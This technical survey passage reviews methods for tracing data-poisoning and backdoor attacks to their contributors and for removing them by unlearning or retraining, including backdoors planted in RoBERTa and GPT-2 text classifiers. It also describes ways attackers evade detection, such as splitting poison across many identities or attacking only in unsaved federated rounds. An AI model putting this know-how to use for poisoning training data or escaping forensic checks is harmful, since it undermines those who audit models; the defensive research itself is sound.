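A backdoor can come close to meeting the theorem's condition. If no clean photograph has a yellow square, a large enough network can learn to classify ordinary signs correctly and signs with the square as the attacker wants. The condition fails if the clean data include correctly labeled stop signs with the square, or if the network is too small to learn both rules.

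Unlike in the theorem, real contributors rarely hold exact copies of each other's data, and training usually stops before reaching the minimum. The theorem itself also allows several best models, which may treat a new photograph differently even though they agree on the training data. Exact removal might therefore weaken a real attack slightly. But Lin and colleagues found that a backdoor can survive the random removal of half the training data, so the investigator can't rely on seeing an effect.

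### Why approximate unlearning does better

The fine-tuning used by Shan and colleagues, and also tested by Rose and colleagues, trains the classifier on town A's stickered signs to be unsure about stickered signs, rather than just removing town A's signs. This counteracts what it learns from town B's photographs.

The formula given earlier, $p + s(1/C - p)$, shows how far the probability $p$ of the attacker's output falls when a model with $C$ classes forgets a share $s$ of the poison. An ideal model's probabilities for an input match the mix of labels it has seen on such inputs. Suppose four contributors hold equal amounts of poison, there are ten classes, and the model is initially certain of the attacker's output. After the model unlearns one contributor, three quarters of the stickered images still have the attacker's label, and the other quarter have all ten labels equally. The probability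 of the attacker's output falls to

$$\tfrac{3}{4}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot\tfrac{1}{10} = 0.775.$$

Exact removal would leave it at 1, because all the remaining stickered images have the attacker's label. The same calculation for other numbers of culprits gives the following results.

| Equal poisoned contributors | Attacker's output after exact removal of one | Attacker's output after approximate unlearning of one | Loss after approximate unlearning |
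|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Near 0 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.775 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.12 |

With two or more culprits, the attacker's output is still the most likely one after the model unlearns any single contributor. A service that only checks whether the misclassification is gone would therefore clear everyone. The loss is a much more sensitive test. If the model was 99.99% confident before unlearning, its loss was about 0.0001, and unlearning one of four culprits still raises it more than 2,000-fold.

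This sensitivity also causes false accusations. Rose and colleagues found that when the model unlearned an honest contributor's data, the loss on the attack event could vary over several orders of magnitude. When the starting loss is very close to zero, a tiny change in confidence can look like a large effect.

An attacker can make honest contributors look guilty. Rose and colleagues built a backdoor in which the same trigger changes each class into a different one. In the traffic-sign example, the sticker might turn stop signs into speed limits, speed limits into warnings, and warnings into stop signs. The classifier has to recognise the sign before it can give the attacker's output. Unlearning an honest town's photographs can make the classifier worse at recognising signs, which also weakens the attack, so the town appears to have contributed to it.

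Rose and colleagues tested this attack with ten contributors on CIFAR-10. Unlearning identified 79% of the malicious contributors when there was one and 19% when there were four. When they also gave many of the poisoned images random labels, unlearning scored 0.32 at ranking a single malicious contributor, on the scale where 1 means that contributor always comes first. A random ranking would score 0.29 on average.

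### Comparing gradients instead of removing data

UTrace, the method that Rose and colleagues propose, avoids removal altogether. It measures whether training on an example pushes the model towards the attacker's output. If training takes a small step on example $z$ with learning rate $\eta$, the parameters change by $-\eta\, g(z)$, where $g(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on that example. Let $g(a)$ be the gradient of the loss on the attack event, measured against the attacker's label. The step changes the loss on the event by approximately

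$$-\eta\,\langle g(z), g(a)\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. A positive inner product therefore means that the step made the attacker's output more likely. TracIn, an earlier method for estimating influence, adds up these effects over several saved stages of training, called checkpoints.

*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) showed why TracIn can miss poison. The gradients TracIn uses shrink as the model becomes more confident in an example's label. In a two-class model that gives the label a probability $p$, the gradient is proportional to $1-p$. This factor is 4,000 times smaller for an example the model gets right with 99.99% confidence than for one it gets right with 60% confidence. Poisoned examples often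 end up with very low losses because the trigger is easy to learn and the examples reinforce one another, so planting more copies can make each one appear less influential.

They demonstrated this with a deliberately easy problem. They trained networks to tell 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes apart, and added 150 handwritten zeros labelled as airplanes. The networks classified every new handwritten zero as an airplane. Networks trained without the added zeros did so only about half the time, so the 150 examples were responsible. But across 30 networks, none of the four existing influence estimators they tried consistently placed the zeros among the five most influential examples. During training, the loss on the zeros was usually several orders of magnitude lower than on the photographs.

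Their solution is to divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. In the notation above, the score of example $z$ becomes

$$I(z) = \sum_{t} \eta_t\, \frac{\langle g_t(z),\, g_t(a)\rangle}{\lVert g_t(z)\rVert\;\lVert g_t(a)\rVert},$$

where $t$ runs over the checkpoints. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so it is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Hammoudeh and Lowd call the score gradient aggregated similarity, or GAS. With this correction, every estimator they tested ranked the handwritten zeros much better, and GAS did best.

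GAS handles duplicates well for another reason. The original form of TracIn counts an example only when training uses it, so two identical images can get different scores depending on when each one came up. GAS scores every example at every checkpoint, so identical images get identical scores. As Rose and colleagues point out, an example's score at a given set of parameters also doesn't depend on how many copies of it are in the training data. Extra copies still affect how the parameters develop, so GAS isn't completely immune to duplication, but the copies no longer hide one another's effects.

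UTrace gives each contributor a single score by averaging the $k$ highest scores among their examples. If it averaged over all the examples and only 0.1% were poisoned, the clean ones would drown out the signal. Rose and colleagues use $k=32$ for CIFAR-10 and take gradients from only the last layer or two of the network.

The best $k$ varies between attacks. Values below 16 worked less well on CIFAR-10. With the yellow-square attack and four malicious contributors, UTrace identified nearly all of them at $k=32$ but fewer than 40% at $k=64$. With another attack, it did best at $k=256$. Rose and colleagues think that innocent examples dilute the score when $k$ is too large. But in the yellow-square attack, the four contributors each had about 625 of the 2,500 poisoned images, so a contributor's 64 highest scores could all have come from poisoned images. Whatever the cause, an investigator who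 doesn't know the type of attack has no reliable way to choose $k$.

### Results with twenty contributors

Rose and colleagues compared the two methods by dividing CIFAR-10 among 20 contributors and spreading a fixed amount of poison over two, four, six or eight of them. They tested the yellow-square backdoor with 2,500 poisoned images and a subpopulation attack with 1,000. A subpopulation attack makes the model misclassify a whole cluster of similar photographs, such as one kind of airplane, without a trigger. The attacker chooses the cluster and adds wrongly labelled images like those in it.

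To set each method's threshold for flagging a contributor, they trained models on clean data, scored the contributors for the models' ordinary mistakes, and chose the threshold that would flag only 0.1% of them. The table shows the percentage of malicious contributors that each method flagged in the attacks, followed by the percentage of honest contributors it wrongly flagged.

| Attack | Malicious contributors | Unlearning | UTrace |
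|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | 2 of 20 | 100 / 2.4 | 89 / 0.1 |
| Yellow square | 4 of 20 | 100 / 2.0 | 84 / 0 |
| Yellow square | 6 of 20 | 100 / 1.4 | 70 / 0 |
| Yellow square | 8 of 20 | 100 / 0.3 | 43 / 0 |
| Subpopulation | 2 of 20 | 40 / 0 | 96 / 0.4 |
| Subpopulation | 4 of 20 | 8 / 0 | 90 / 0.05 |
| Subpopulation | 6 of 20 | 1 / 0 | 79 / 0 |
| Subpopulation | 8 of 20 | 0 / 0 | 60 / 0 |

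On the yellow square, unlearning found every malicious contributor, even when there were eight. This fits the formula's prediction that the loss rises from almost nothing to about 0.12 when the model unlearns one of eight equal culprits. But with two culprits, unlearning also flagged 2.4% of the honest contributors, 24 times the rate its threshold was supposed to allow. With 18 honest contributors, that is about four false accusations in every ten investigations. UTrace missed more culprits but hardly ever flagged honest contributors.

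On the subpopulation attack, unlearning went from finding 40% of the culprits to finding none as their number grew. The formula doesn't apply here because the clean data include similar photographs with correct labels. Those photographs already make the model less confident in the attacker's output, so unlearning an eighth of the poison probably changes the loss too little to stand out. UTrace also got worse, but it still found 60% of the culprits when there were eight. With two culprits, it raised false alarms at four times the intended rate.

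Much of the decline comes from the threshold, because both methods still ranked the culprits well. A ranking score of 1 means every malicious contributor ranks above every honest one. With eight culprits in the subpopulation attack, unlearning flagged nobody but still scored 0.90, and UTrace scored 0.99.

The likely reason is that Rose and colleagues standardise the scores, which normally means measuring how many standard deviations each contributor's score is from the average. If two of 20 contributors have the same high score and the rest have the same low one, each culprit is 3 standard deviations above the average. With eight culprits, each is only 1.2 above it. A group of attackers can therefore stay below a threshold like this by raising the average.

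The gap between ranking and flagging was even wider in a text experiment. Rose and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. Four of the ten contributors had poisoned their reviews by rewriting them in a biblical style. Both methods ranked all four above the honest contributors every time, but unlearning flagged only 5% of the poisoners, while UTrace flagged 85%. An investigator could have found all four from either ranking, but only by knowing how many names to take from the top.

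Neither method coped well with correctly labelled poison spread over several contributors. With four of ten contributors malicious, both methods flagged no culprits for Witches' Brew. For the Sleeper Agent backdoor, unlearning flagged 9% and UTrace 0.2%. UTrace also relies on the poison's gradients lining up with those of the attack event. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might be able to avoid this alignment by changing the network's internal features in a way only indirectly related to the attack.

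### How Shapley values share the responsibility

Rose and colleagues didn't include Shapley values in their comparison, but the axioms determine the values of contributors who hold identical poison. If the investigator takes the honest data as given, and $k$ identical culprits together raise the probability of the attacker's output from 0 to 1, each has a Shapley value of $1/k$, as in the small games discussed earlier.

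Towns A and B would therefore get 1/2 each, while exact removal gives both of them zero. Approximate unlearning, which relabels the forgotten examples, happens to give almost the same answer as the Shapley value in this case. With ten classes, the formula predicts that unlearning one of $k$ equal culprits lowers the probability of the attacker's output by $0.9/k$, close to the Shapley value of $1/k$.

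Shapley values and approximate unlearning divide the blame differently when the contributors hold unequal amounts. Suppose the attack needs 100 poisoned images, and A supplies 100 while B and C supply 50 each. The attack survives the removal of any one contributor, so all three leave-one-out effects are again zero. If the contributors are added in random order, A completes the attack two thirds of the time, and B and C one sixth of the time each. These fractions are their Shapley values. The effect of approximate unlearning depends only on the amounts, and by the formula, forgetting A lowers the probability by 0.45, while forgetting B or C lowers it by about 0.22. A's share of the blame is larger under the Shapley value because A could have carried out the attack alone.

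When blame is divided equally, each contributor's share shrinks as copies multiply. With 40 identical culprits, each one's Shapley value is only 0.025, so they would all fall below a fixed threshold of, say, 0.1. An attacker who can register under many names can exploit this deliberately. But the group's total score does not shrink, so if an investigator has other evidence that certain contributors belong together, such as a shared payment account, adding up their scores recovers the full effect.

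### Tracing clients in federated learning

In federated learning, each contributor, called a client, trains on its own data. In every round, a server sends out the current model, the clients adjust it to fit their data, and the server combines their adjustments into a new model. The server receives each client's adjustment but not its data, so it has no examples to score or unlearn. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (NeurIPS 2025) uses these adjustments in a method called FLForensics.

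By default, the server saves the model and the clients' adjustments in every tenth round. After an attack, FLForensics gives client $i$ the score

$$s_i = -\sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla\ell(x_a, y_a; w_t)^{\top} g_t^{(i)},$$

where $w_t$ is the shared model in a saved round $t$, $g_t^{(i)}$ is the client's adjustment, and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. The reasoning is the same as for TracIn. A client gets a positive score if its adjustments lowered the loss on the attack event, and so made the attacker's output more likely.

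This score can also be high for honest clients. Suppose one town has photographed almost nothing but speed-limit signs. Its adjustments push the model towards "speed limit" for any input, including the stickered stop sign. FLForensics therefore calculates a second score, $s_i'$, using random noise in place of the attack event but keeping the label $y_a$. The town should score high on both. A malicious client should score high on the attack event but low on the noise, and most honest clients should score low on both.

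FLForensics then clusters the clients by their two scores, using an algorithm that doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. It treats clusters with a positive average $s_i$ as suspects. For each suspect cluster, it divides the total of $s_i'$ by the total of $s_i$, and it flags the cluster if this ratio is no higher than the ratio for all the suspect clusters combined.

The researchers prove that malicious clients have scores at least as high as those of most honest clients on the attack event, and a gap $s_i' - s_i$ no larger than that of any honest client. This follows largely from their definition of an attack, which assumes that in every saved round, a malicious client's adjustment leaves the loss on the event no higher than an honest client's would, and the loss on an ordinary input with the same label no lower. If the loss is also approximately linear for small adjustments, adding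 up the rounds gives the result. The proof therefore shows that the scores suit attacks that fit this definition, but not that real attacks fit it.

Most of the FLForensics experiments had 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. Across three attacks and five datasets, the method classified 95% to 100% of the clients correctly. In a backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, it flagged 10 of the 80 honest clients when run without the noise score and none when the score was included. Those ten may well have been clients with many images of the attacker's chosen class, since the experiment gave most of each class's images to a tenth of the clients.

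FLForensics also worked when a large share of the clients were malicious. On the same backdoor, it found all the culprits when there were 10 or 20, all but one of 30, and all but two of 40, and it flagged no honest clients. This looks much better than UTrace's results with eight of 20, and clustering may be part of the reason, since it doesn't require the culprits to be rare. But Rose and colleagues spread a fixed amount of poison over more contributors, while each additional malicious client in the FLForensics test added its own poison. The FLForensics results therefore don't show that it can find poison spread very thinly.

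The researchers also ran the clustering and unlearning method of Shan and colleagues on all the clients' data, then flagged each client whose share of suspicious examples was above average. This found every malicious client in 13 of the 15 combinations of attack and dataset, even though the poison was spread over a fifth of the clients. Unlearning can therefore deal with poison from many contributors if the investigator groups examples by their gradients before working out who supplied them. But this approach also flagged 12.5% of the honest clients in the main CIFAR-10 backdoor test, and more than a third in the worst case.

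Unequal class sizes may explain some of those errors. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* also includes a test with ordinary centralized training on 20,431 CIFAR-10 images, unevenly divided among classes, with a trigger in 10% of the images. The attacker's chosen class was one of the larger ones. Shan and colleagues' method found all the poisoned images but also flagged 19% of the clean ones, so about 37% of the images it flagged were poisoned. FLForensics, which treated each image as a client, flagged 0.8% of the clean images and missed 0.5% of the poisoned ones. Shan and colleagues' reported precision of over 98% may therefore not hold for unbalanced data, although this evidence comes from a team with a competing method.

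FLForensics will flag somebody as long as any cluster has a positive average score, even if no one poisoned the model. This is because the ratio for all the suspects together is a weighted average of the clusters' ratios, so at least one cluster must be at or below it. In one test, where the attacker used a trigger so small that the attack worked only 0.1% of the time, FLForensics flagged ten honest clients and none of the 20 malicious ones.

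To guard against this, the researchers suggest first checking whether the suspects' scores for the event are similar to their scores for the noise. If they are, the event is probably an ordinary error. This check correctly recognised 48 of 50 attack events and 49 of 50 ordinary errors, so an investigator should run it before flagging anyone.

Malicious clients can also try to hide by behaving honestly some of the time. When each one attacked in only half the rounds, chosen at random, the attack success rate fell from 68% to 55% and FLForensics missed 10% of the culprits. When they attacked in a fifth of the rounds, it missed 35%, but the attack worked only 20% of the time. The researchers conclude that evading FLForensics makes an attack less effective. They did not test clients who know which rounds the server saves and behave honestly only in those. Such clients could attack in nine rounds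 out of ten and leave little evidence in the saved rounds, so the server should choose which rounds to save at random and keep the choice secret.

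## Does forgetting or deleting the identified examples remove the misbehaviour?

Retraining a model without any of the poisoned examples removes the misbehaviour they caused. Approximate unlearning often leaves some of it in place, even when it targets every poisoned example. Retraining can also fail if some poisoned examples remain in the training data.

Unlearning can be used to test which training examples caused the misbehaviour, and later to repair the model. These uses need different standards because the investigator discards the altered model after each test, whereas the owner wants to keep using the repaired one.

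For a cure, the natural standard is the one that Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for. Training is partly random, so retraining on the data without the forgotten set produces a range of possible models. Unlearning succeeds if its results are hard to tell apart from those models:

$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\, \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau,$$

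where $\Theta'$ is the model after unlearning, $\Theta_R$ is the retrained model, $\mathcal{L}$ gives the probability distribution over possible models, and $\tau$ is a tolerance. Yoon and colleagues write about language models, and they class methods that push a model towards uncertain answers as "obfuscation". The fine-tuning that Shan and colleagues use does just that to the forgotten cluster. It falls short of this standard, but it can still show whether the attack relied on the cluster.

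### Forgetting a complete list of poison

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) gave eight unlearning methods every poisoned example and measured how much of the poisoning's effect remained. They tested the methods on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and on a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 language model fine-tuned to judge film reviews. Each method could use up to a tenth of the original training compute.

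Four of the methods train only on the remaining data. One continues training the whole model, another does the same with random noise added to each step, a third continues training only the last layers, and the fourth retrains the last layers from scratch. The other four methods use the poison. Gradient ascent raises the model's loss on it, and NegGrad+ combines this with ordinary training on the remaining data. SCRUB pushes the model's answers on the poison away from its original answers while keeping its answers on the remaining data close to the originals. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) shrinks the parameters that matter most to the poison.

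No method matched retraining across all the attacks. The table gives test accuracy in percent for the attack with the most detailed figures, which lowers overall accuracy using 750 to 1,250 poisoned images. A model retrained without the poison reached 89.2%.

| Model | 750 poisoned | 1,000 poisoned | 1,250 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, before unlearning | 81.7 | 77.2 | 69.6 |
| Continued training on the rest | 87.7 | 87.6 | 86.7 |
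| SCRUB | 85.5 | 85.5 | 84.2 |
| Continued training, last layers only | 71.2 | 72.7 | 63.8 |
| Last layers retrained from scratch | 49.9 | 50.7 | 43.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Continued training and SCRUB each recovered most of the lost accuracy, although Pawelczyk and colleagues write that SCRUB failed completely against this attack. The two methods that changed only the last layers did more harm than the poison, and gradient ascent reduced the model's accuracy to that of random guessing among ten classes.

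Continued training generally failed against Witches' Brew, a triggerless attack that uses correctly labelled poison. Gradient ascent partly removed that attack from the image classifier, but accuracy fell by well over ten percentage points. For the film reviews, the attacker used the word "Disney" as a trigger in 355 of the 25,000 training reviews, and no method fully removed the backdoor.

The fourth attack is really a test for traces. Pawelczyk and colleagues added faint random noise $\xi$ to some training images and kept a record of it. Afterwards they took the clean version of each image, computed the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to its pixels, and measured how well it lined up with the noise:

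$$I = \frac{\langle g, \xi\rangle}{\epsilon\,\lVert g\rVert},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the scale of the noise. If the model has kept no trace, $I$ varies around zero like a standard normal variable, and an auditor who accepts 1% false alarms will recognise 1% of the noisy images by luck. On CIFAR-10, with 750 noisy images, the auditor recognised 2.8% before unlearning and 2.8% after continued training. Continued training with added noise brought this down to 1.5%, with accuracy 2.6 points below that of a retrained model. This noise never made the model misbehave, however, so the result says more about privacy than about curing an attack.

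*MUBox* (2025), a second comparison of unlearning methods, also assumed that the owner had identified all the poison. Its results on CIFAR-10 again depended heavily on the attack. With mislabelled images, one method kept the model accurate when it had to forget 2,500 of them but not 5,000.

### Why the poison survives

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that a method with a small compute budget may stop before it has moved the model's parameters far enough. They trained a simple classifier on a network's internal features and found that removing 384 poisoned images moved the parameters much further than removing 384 random clean ones.

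The other possible explanation is that the poison may shift the parameters in directions that clean data hardly affect, in which case further training on clean data cannot shift them back. The researchers tested this on a linear regression with 10,000 artificial examples. The change needed to undo the poison was almost at right angles to the updates that clean data produced. The change needed to remove 3,200 clean examples was about as large, but it was not nearly at right angles to those updates.

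The second explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Only 50 of the 1,000 input features in the artificial data varied much, so clean examples could do little to correct the weights on the other 950. The regression also used the attack that lowers general accuracy. In the image classifier, continued training on clean data mostly reversed that attack. Distance and direction may matter to different degrees in different attacks.

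### What a partial cure means for traceback

An investigator who uses unlearning to trace poison needs only a clear rise in the loss on the attack event. If unlearning a cluster lowers the model's confidence in the attacker's output from 91% to 60%, the loss rises from 0.09 to 0.51, which is reason to suspect the cluster even though the attack still works. Shan and colleagues accurately traced Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, where Pawelczyk and colleagues found no satisfactory way to remove the attack's effect. These results suggest that unlearning can locate poison that it can't cleanly remove, although the two teams used different unlearning methods and nobody has compared them on the same poisoned model. Shan and colleagues' fine-tuning also trains on the suspect cluster, so it does not depend on clean data to reverse the poison's effect.

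Imperfect forgetting misleads the investigator in two ways. If forgetting a poisoned cluster leaves the loss on the attack event unchanged, the investigator wrongly rules that cluster out. This is the risk with methods that never train on the suspected examples. If the method damages the whole model, the loss rises whichever cluster the model forgets, so a clean cluster looks poisoned. To guard against this second error, the investigator can make the model forget a random cluster of the same size and count only the rise in loss beyond what that causes.

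The loss on the forgotten examples is not a reliable measure of forgetting. Pawelczyk and colleagues point out that a model retrained without a random set of ordinary images would still classify most of them correctly, so a high loss on those images may be a sign of damage rather than forgetting.

### When some of the poison is still in the data

In practice, the investigator will rarely find all the poisoned examples. The retrained model then learns the backdoor from those that remain, much as it does when two contributors poison the data and the investigator removes only one contributor's examples.

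In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) measured this on CIFAR-10 with 450 poisoned images, 1% of the training data. They used three triggers: a small white patch, a faint noise pattern blended over the whole image, and a slight warping of the image. The table shows the attack success rate in percent after retraining without the known poison.

| Share of poison known | Patch | Blend | Warp |
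|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 94.6 | 99.9 | 77.1 |
| 10% | 94.8 | 99.9 | 76.1 |
| 25% | 94.3 | 99.9 | 70.2 |
| 100% | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

A more exact way of forgetting doesn't help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built models for which deletion is provably the same as retraining. Each input $z$ becomes a list of features $\phi_z$ by a rule fixed before any training, and the weights follow from two sums over the training data:

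$$W = (G + \lambda I)^{-1}B, \qquad G = \sum_z \phi_z\phi_z^{\top}, \qquad B = \sum_z \phi_z y_z^{\top},$$

where $y_z$ encodes the label, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps the weights small. To delete an example, one subtracts its terms from both sums and solves again. In 2,400 deletion requests, this matched retraining every time apart from rounding error. When they deleted part of the poison from a backdoored model of this kind, they got the same weights as retraining, and so the same backdoor.

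What can help is a method that uses the known poison to find where the model stores the trigger. SSD does this. It estimates how much each parameter $\theta_i$ matters to the known poison, $\Omega_{F,i}$, and to the training data as a whole, $\Omega_{D,i}$, and then shrinks the parameters that matter disproportionately to the poison:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \min\!\left(\frac{\lambda\,\Omega_{D,i}}{\Omega_{F,i}},\,1\right)\theta_i \quad \text{if } \Omega_{F,i} > \alpha\,\Omega_{D,i}.$$

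Here $\lambda$ controls how strongly the parameters shrink. Because all the poisoned images share the trigger, shrinking those parameters also weakens the effect of the unidentified ones. SSD does no further training, so the model cannot relearn the trigger from them.

The parameter $\alpha$, which sets how many of the model's parameters to change, is hard to choose. Accuracy on the training data is a misleading guide, because a successfully repaired model no longer predicts the attacker's labels on the poisoned examples that weren't identified, and the lower accuracy looks like damage. In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) instead measure how often the model predicts the attacker's labels on the known poisoned examples, and lower $\alpha$ until this rate falls to 20% of its starting value. They don't aim for zero because some poisoned images really do belong to the attacker's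 class. They also changed how SSD estimates importance, to make it less sensitive to outliers.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, using 100, 500 or 1,000 poisoned images. They knew between 10% and 100% of the poisoned images, or just one in a separate test. A model is "healed" to the extent that it gives triggered images their true class, compared with a model retrained without any poison.

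| Method | Healed, 10–100% known | Change in accuracy (points) | Healed, one image known |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 18.2% | 0 | 18.2% |
| Retraining without the known poison | 40.7% | +0.04 | 19.5% |
| SSD | 83.4% | −5.7 | 18.2% |
| *Potion* | 93.7% | −1.4 | 68.0% |

Retraining's average of 40.7% includes the cases in which all the poison was known. Retraining works by definition in those cases, so it did worse than 40.7% in the others.

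A single known example was often enough to repair much of the damage. But Schoepf and colleagues tested only attacks with triggers: white pixels, a wave pattern and a patch that moves between corners. The poisoned images in a triggerless attack may share no such feature. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that SSD failed even when all the poison was known, and they attributed the difference to their attacks being more adversarial. This repair also produces no list of the remaining poison, so an investigator cannot identify anyone from it.

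### Starting from one affected input

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), who developed *Delta-Influence*, begin with no known poison at all, only one input that the attack affects. They start from influence functions, which score a training example $z$ by

$$\mathrm{Infl}(z, a) = -\nabla_\theta L(a)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z),$$

where $a$ is the attack event and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. On their own these scores were poor at finding poison. Li and colleagues therefore look at how the scores change when they break the link between the input and the attacker's label. They give the affected image a random label, then blur it, rotate it or alter its colours, and compute the scores again. They repeat this with many different alterations. The influence of a poisoned example drops nearly every time, while that of a clean example usually drops for some alterations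 and not for others. They flag the examples whose influence falls below a threshold in almost all the repetitions.

*Delta-Influence* compared its method with five detectors on three attacks: a faint pattern spread over the whole image, Witches' Brew, and a patch. Poison made up 1% of CIFAR-10 and between 0.25% and 0.7% of CIFAR-100. EK-FAC and TRAK both compute influence scores, and *Delta-Influence* builds on EK-FAC. The table gives precision, then recall, in percent.

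| Detector | CIFAR-10 pattern | CIFAR-10 Witches' Brew | CIFAR-10 patch | CIFAR-100 pattern | CIFAR-100 Witches' Brew | CIFAR-100 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signature | 1.3 / 88 | 1.4 / 97 | 3.6 / 88 | 0.5 / 78 | 0.3 / 35 | 1.3 / 83 |
| Activation clustering | 2.2 / 99 | 2.1 / 93 | 2.2 / 95 | 0.6 / 100 | 0.3 / 55 | 1.6 / 96 |
| Frequency analysis | 0.4 / 3 | 10.2 / 94 | 8.0 / 72 | 0.1 / 2 | 1.8 / 78 | 5.3 / 86 |
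| TRAK | 1.4 / 71 | 1.0 / 50 | 1.9 / 94 | 0.5 / 97 | 0.2 / 48 | 1.4 / 100 |
| EK-FAC | 2.9 / 100 | 0.8 / 17 | 2.8 / 67 | 0.9 / 97 | 0.4 / 47 | 3.2 / 70 |
| *Delta-Influence* | 13.3 / 100 | 3.3 / 19 | 17.6 / 99 | 2.9 / 100 | 2.1 / 62 | 37.3 / 97 |

Retraining without the images that *Delta-Influence* flagged left the attack success rate below 5% in all six cases. The best of the other detectors achieved this in three.

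Forgetting or deleting the flagged examples repairs the model well and hardly reduces test accuracy, but the flags are far too imprecise to justify accusing anyone. To catch all 500 images with the faint pattern in CIFAR-10, *Delta-Influence* flagged about 3,760, so nearly seven in eight were not poisoned. Using more affected inputs helps somewhat. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet with a tenth of the data poisoned, precision against the patch rose from 49% with one affected input to 67% with five, then levelled off.

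Tracing from the attack event also worked better than tracing from a known poisoned example. When Li and colleagues traced Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10 from one of the poisoned training images, they found 8% of the poison, and the attack still worked every time after retraining. They found 19% when they started from the photograph the attack affected, and the attack no longer worked after retraining.

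They also tried other ways of forgetting the flagged images. Continued training on the remaining images did about as well as full retraining. SCRUB and SSD removed the attacks but made the models less accurate, because most of the flagged images were clean. The success of continued training, even on Witches' Brew, conflicts with what Pawelczyk and colleagues found. The difference may be due to the amount of further training or to the thousands of clean images left out of it.

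### Finding the rest of the poison, then retraining

Bhattacharjee and colleagues assumed that the defender knew 45 of the 450 poisoned images and tried to find the rest. They looked for the directions in the network's internal features that best separated those 45 from clean images. They then scored every other training image by how far its features extended in those directions, removed the highest-scoring images along with the 45, and retrained the network.

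They drew up the list in two ways. The first flagged the top 675 images, which assumes the defender knows roughly how much poison there is. The second flagged images using a threshold set from the scores of the known poison.

| Trigger | List | Images flagged | Precision | Recall | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Top 675 | 675 | 58.4% | 97.4% | 1.0% |
| Patch | Threshold | 366 | 100% | 90.3% | 1.3% |
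| Blend | Top 675 | 675 | 60.0% | 100% | 0.2% |
| Blend | Threshold | 362 | 99.5% | 89.0% | 88.6% |
| Warp | Top 675 | 675 | 40.7% | 67.8% | 17.1% |
| Warp | Threshold | 2,060 | 17.9% | 90.0% | 3.0% |

Against the blended pattern, the threshold produced an almost perfectly precise list, but it missed about 45 poisoned images, enough to keep the attack working 88.6% of the time. The longer list included about 270 clean images, but removing everything on it ended the attack. An investigator may therefore need a short list for identifying the people responsible and a long one for retraining.

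Retraining can work even if the defender misses some of the poison, but how much depends on the trigger, so recall alone is not enough to tell whether it will work. With the patch trigger, missing about 40 images left an attack success rate of only 1.3%.

### Backdoors that come back

Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared this with their own edit, which removes the separating directions from one layer of the network without retraining. With 45 known images, the edit cut the attack success rate to 1.5% for the patch, 7.8% for the blend and 5.5% for the warp, and accuracy on clean images fell by at most 0.2 points. Finding more poison and retraining did better on the patch and the blend, and worse on the warp when they used the list of 675. A simplified version of SalUn, an unlearning method that gives the known poison random labels and adjusts only the most relevant parameters, reduced all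 three rates to below 1.5%.

A backdoor can remain in a model even when the attack's success rate is low. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that no test of a model's outputs can show that the model has forgotten something. They take any model that passes the test and attach the original model's internal features to it through connections of weight zero. The outputs stay the same, so the new model also passes, even though it still contains everything the original had learned.

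They therefore checked how quickly each backdoor returned. At every step, they trained the model on 120 clean images and 8 of the known poisoned ones. They compared it with a model that had never been trained on the trigger. The table gives the attack success rate in percent.

| Trigger | Model | Before | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Edited | 1 | 3 | 98 | 99 |
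| Patch | SalUn | 0 | 1 | 87 | 91 |
| Patch | Never poisoned | 1 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| Blend | Edited | 9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Blend | SalUn | 0 | 0 | 50 | 88 |
| Blend | Never poisoned | 0 | 1 | 88 | 98 |
| Warp | Edited | 6 | 10 | 66 | 91 |
| Warp | SalUn | 2 | 2 | 6 | 38 |
| Warp | Never poisoned | 1 | 2 | 8 | 49 |

With the patch trigger, both treated models relearned the attack far sooner than the clean one, so the treatment had hidden the backdoor rather than removed it. For the other two triggers, the evidence on SalUn is mixed. Its models relearned those attacks no faster than a clean model, but when Bhattacharjee and colleagues used the poisoned data to train a new final layer on a SalUn model's internal features, the warp attack succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 2% for a new layer trained on a clean model's features.

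The misbehaviour's return matters to an owner who continues training on data that still contain unfound poison. It would probably take longer to return than in this test, because poison makes up about 0.9% of the full dataset without the known poison, compared with 6% of each batch in the test.

### Testing an accusation by retraining

The strongest test of an attribution is to retrain the model twice, once without the identified examples and once without an equal number of randomly chosen examples, and replay the attack event on both models. Retraining avoids the doubts about approximate forgetting because the new model is never trained on the identified examples. The random removal shows how often the attack would have disappeared anyway.

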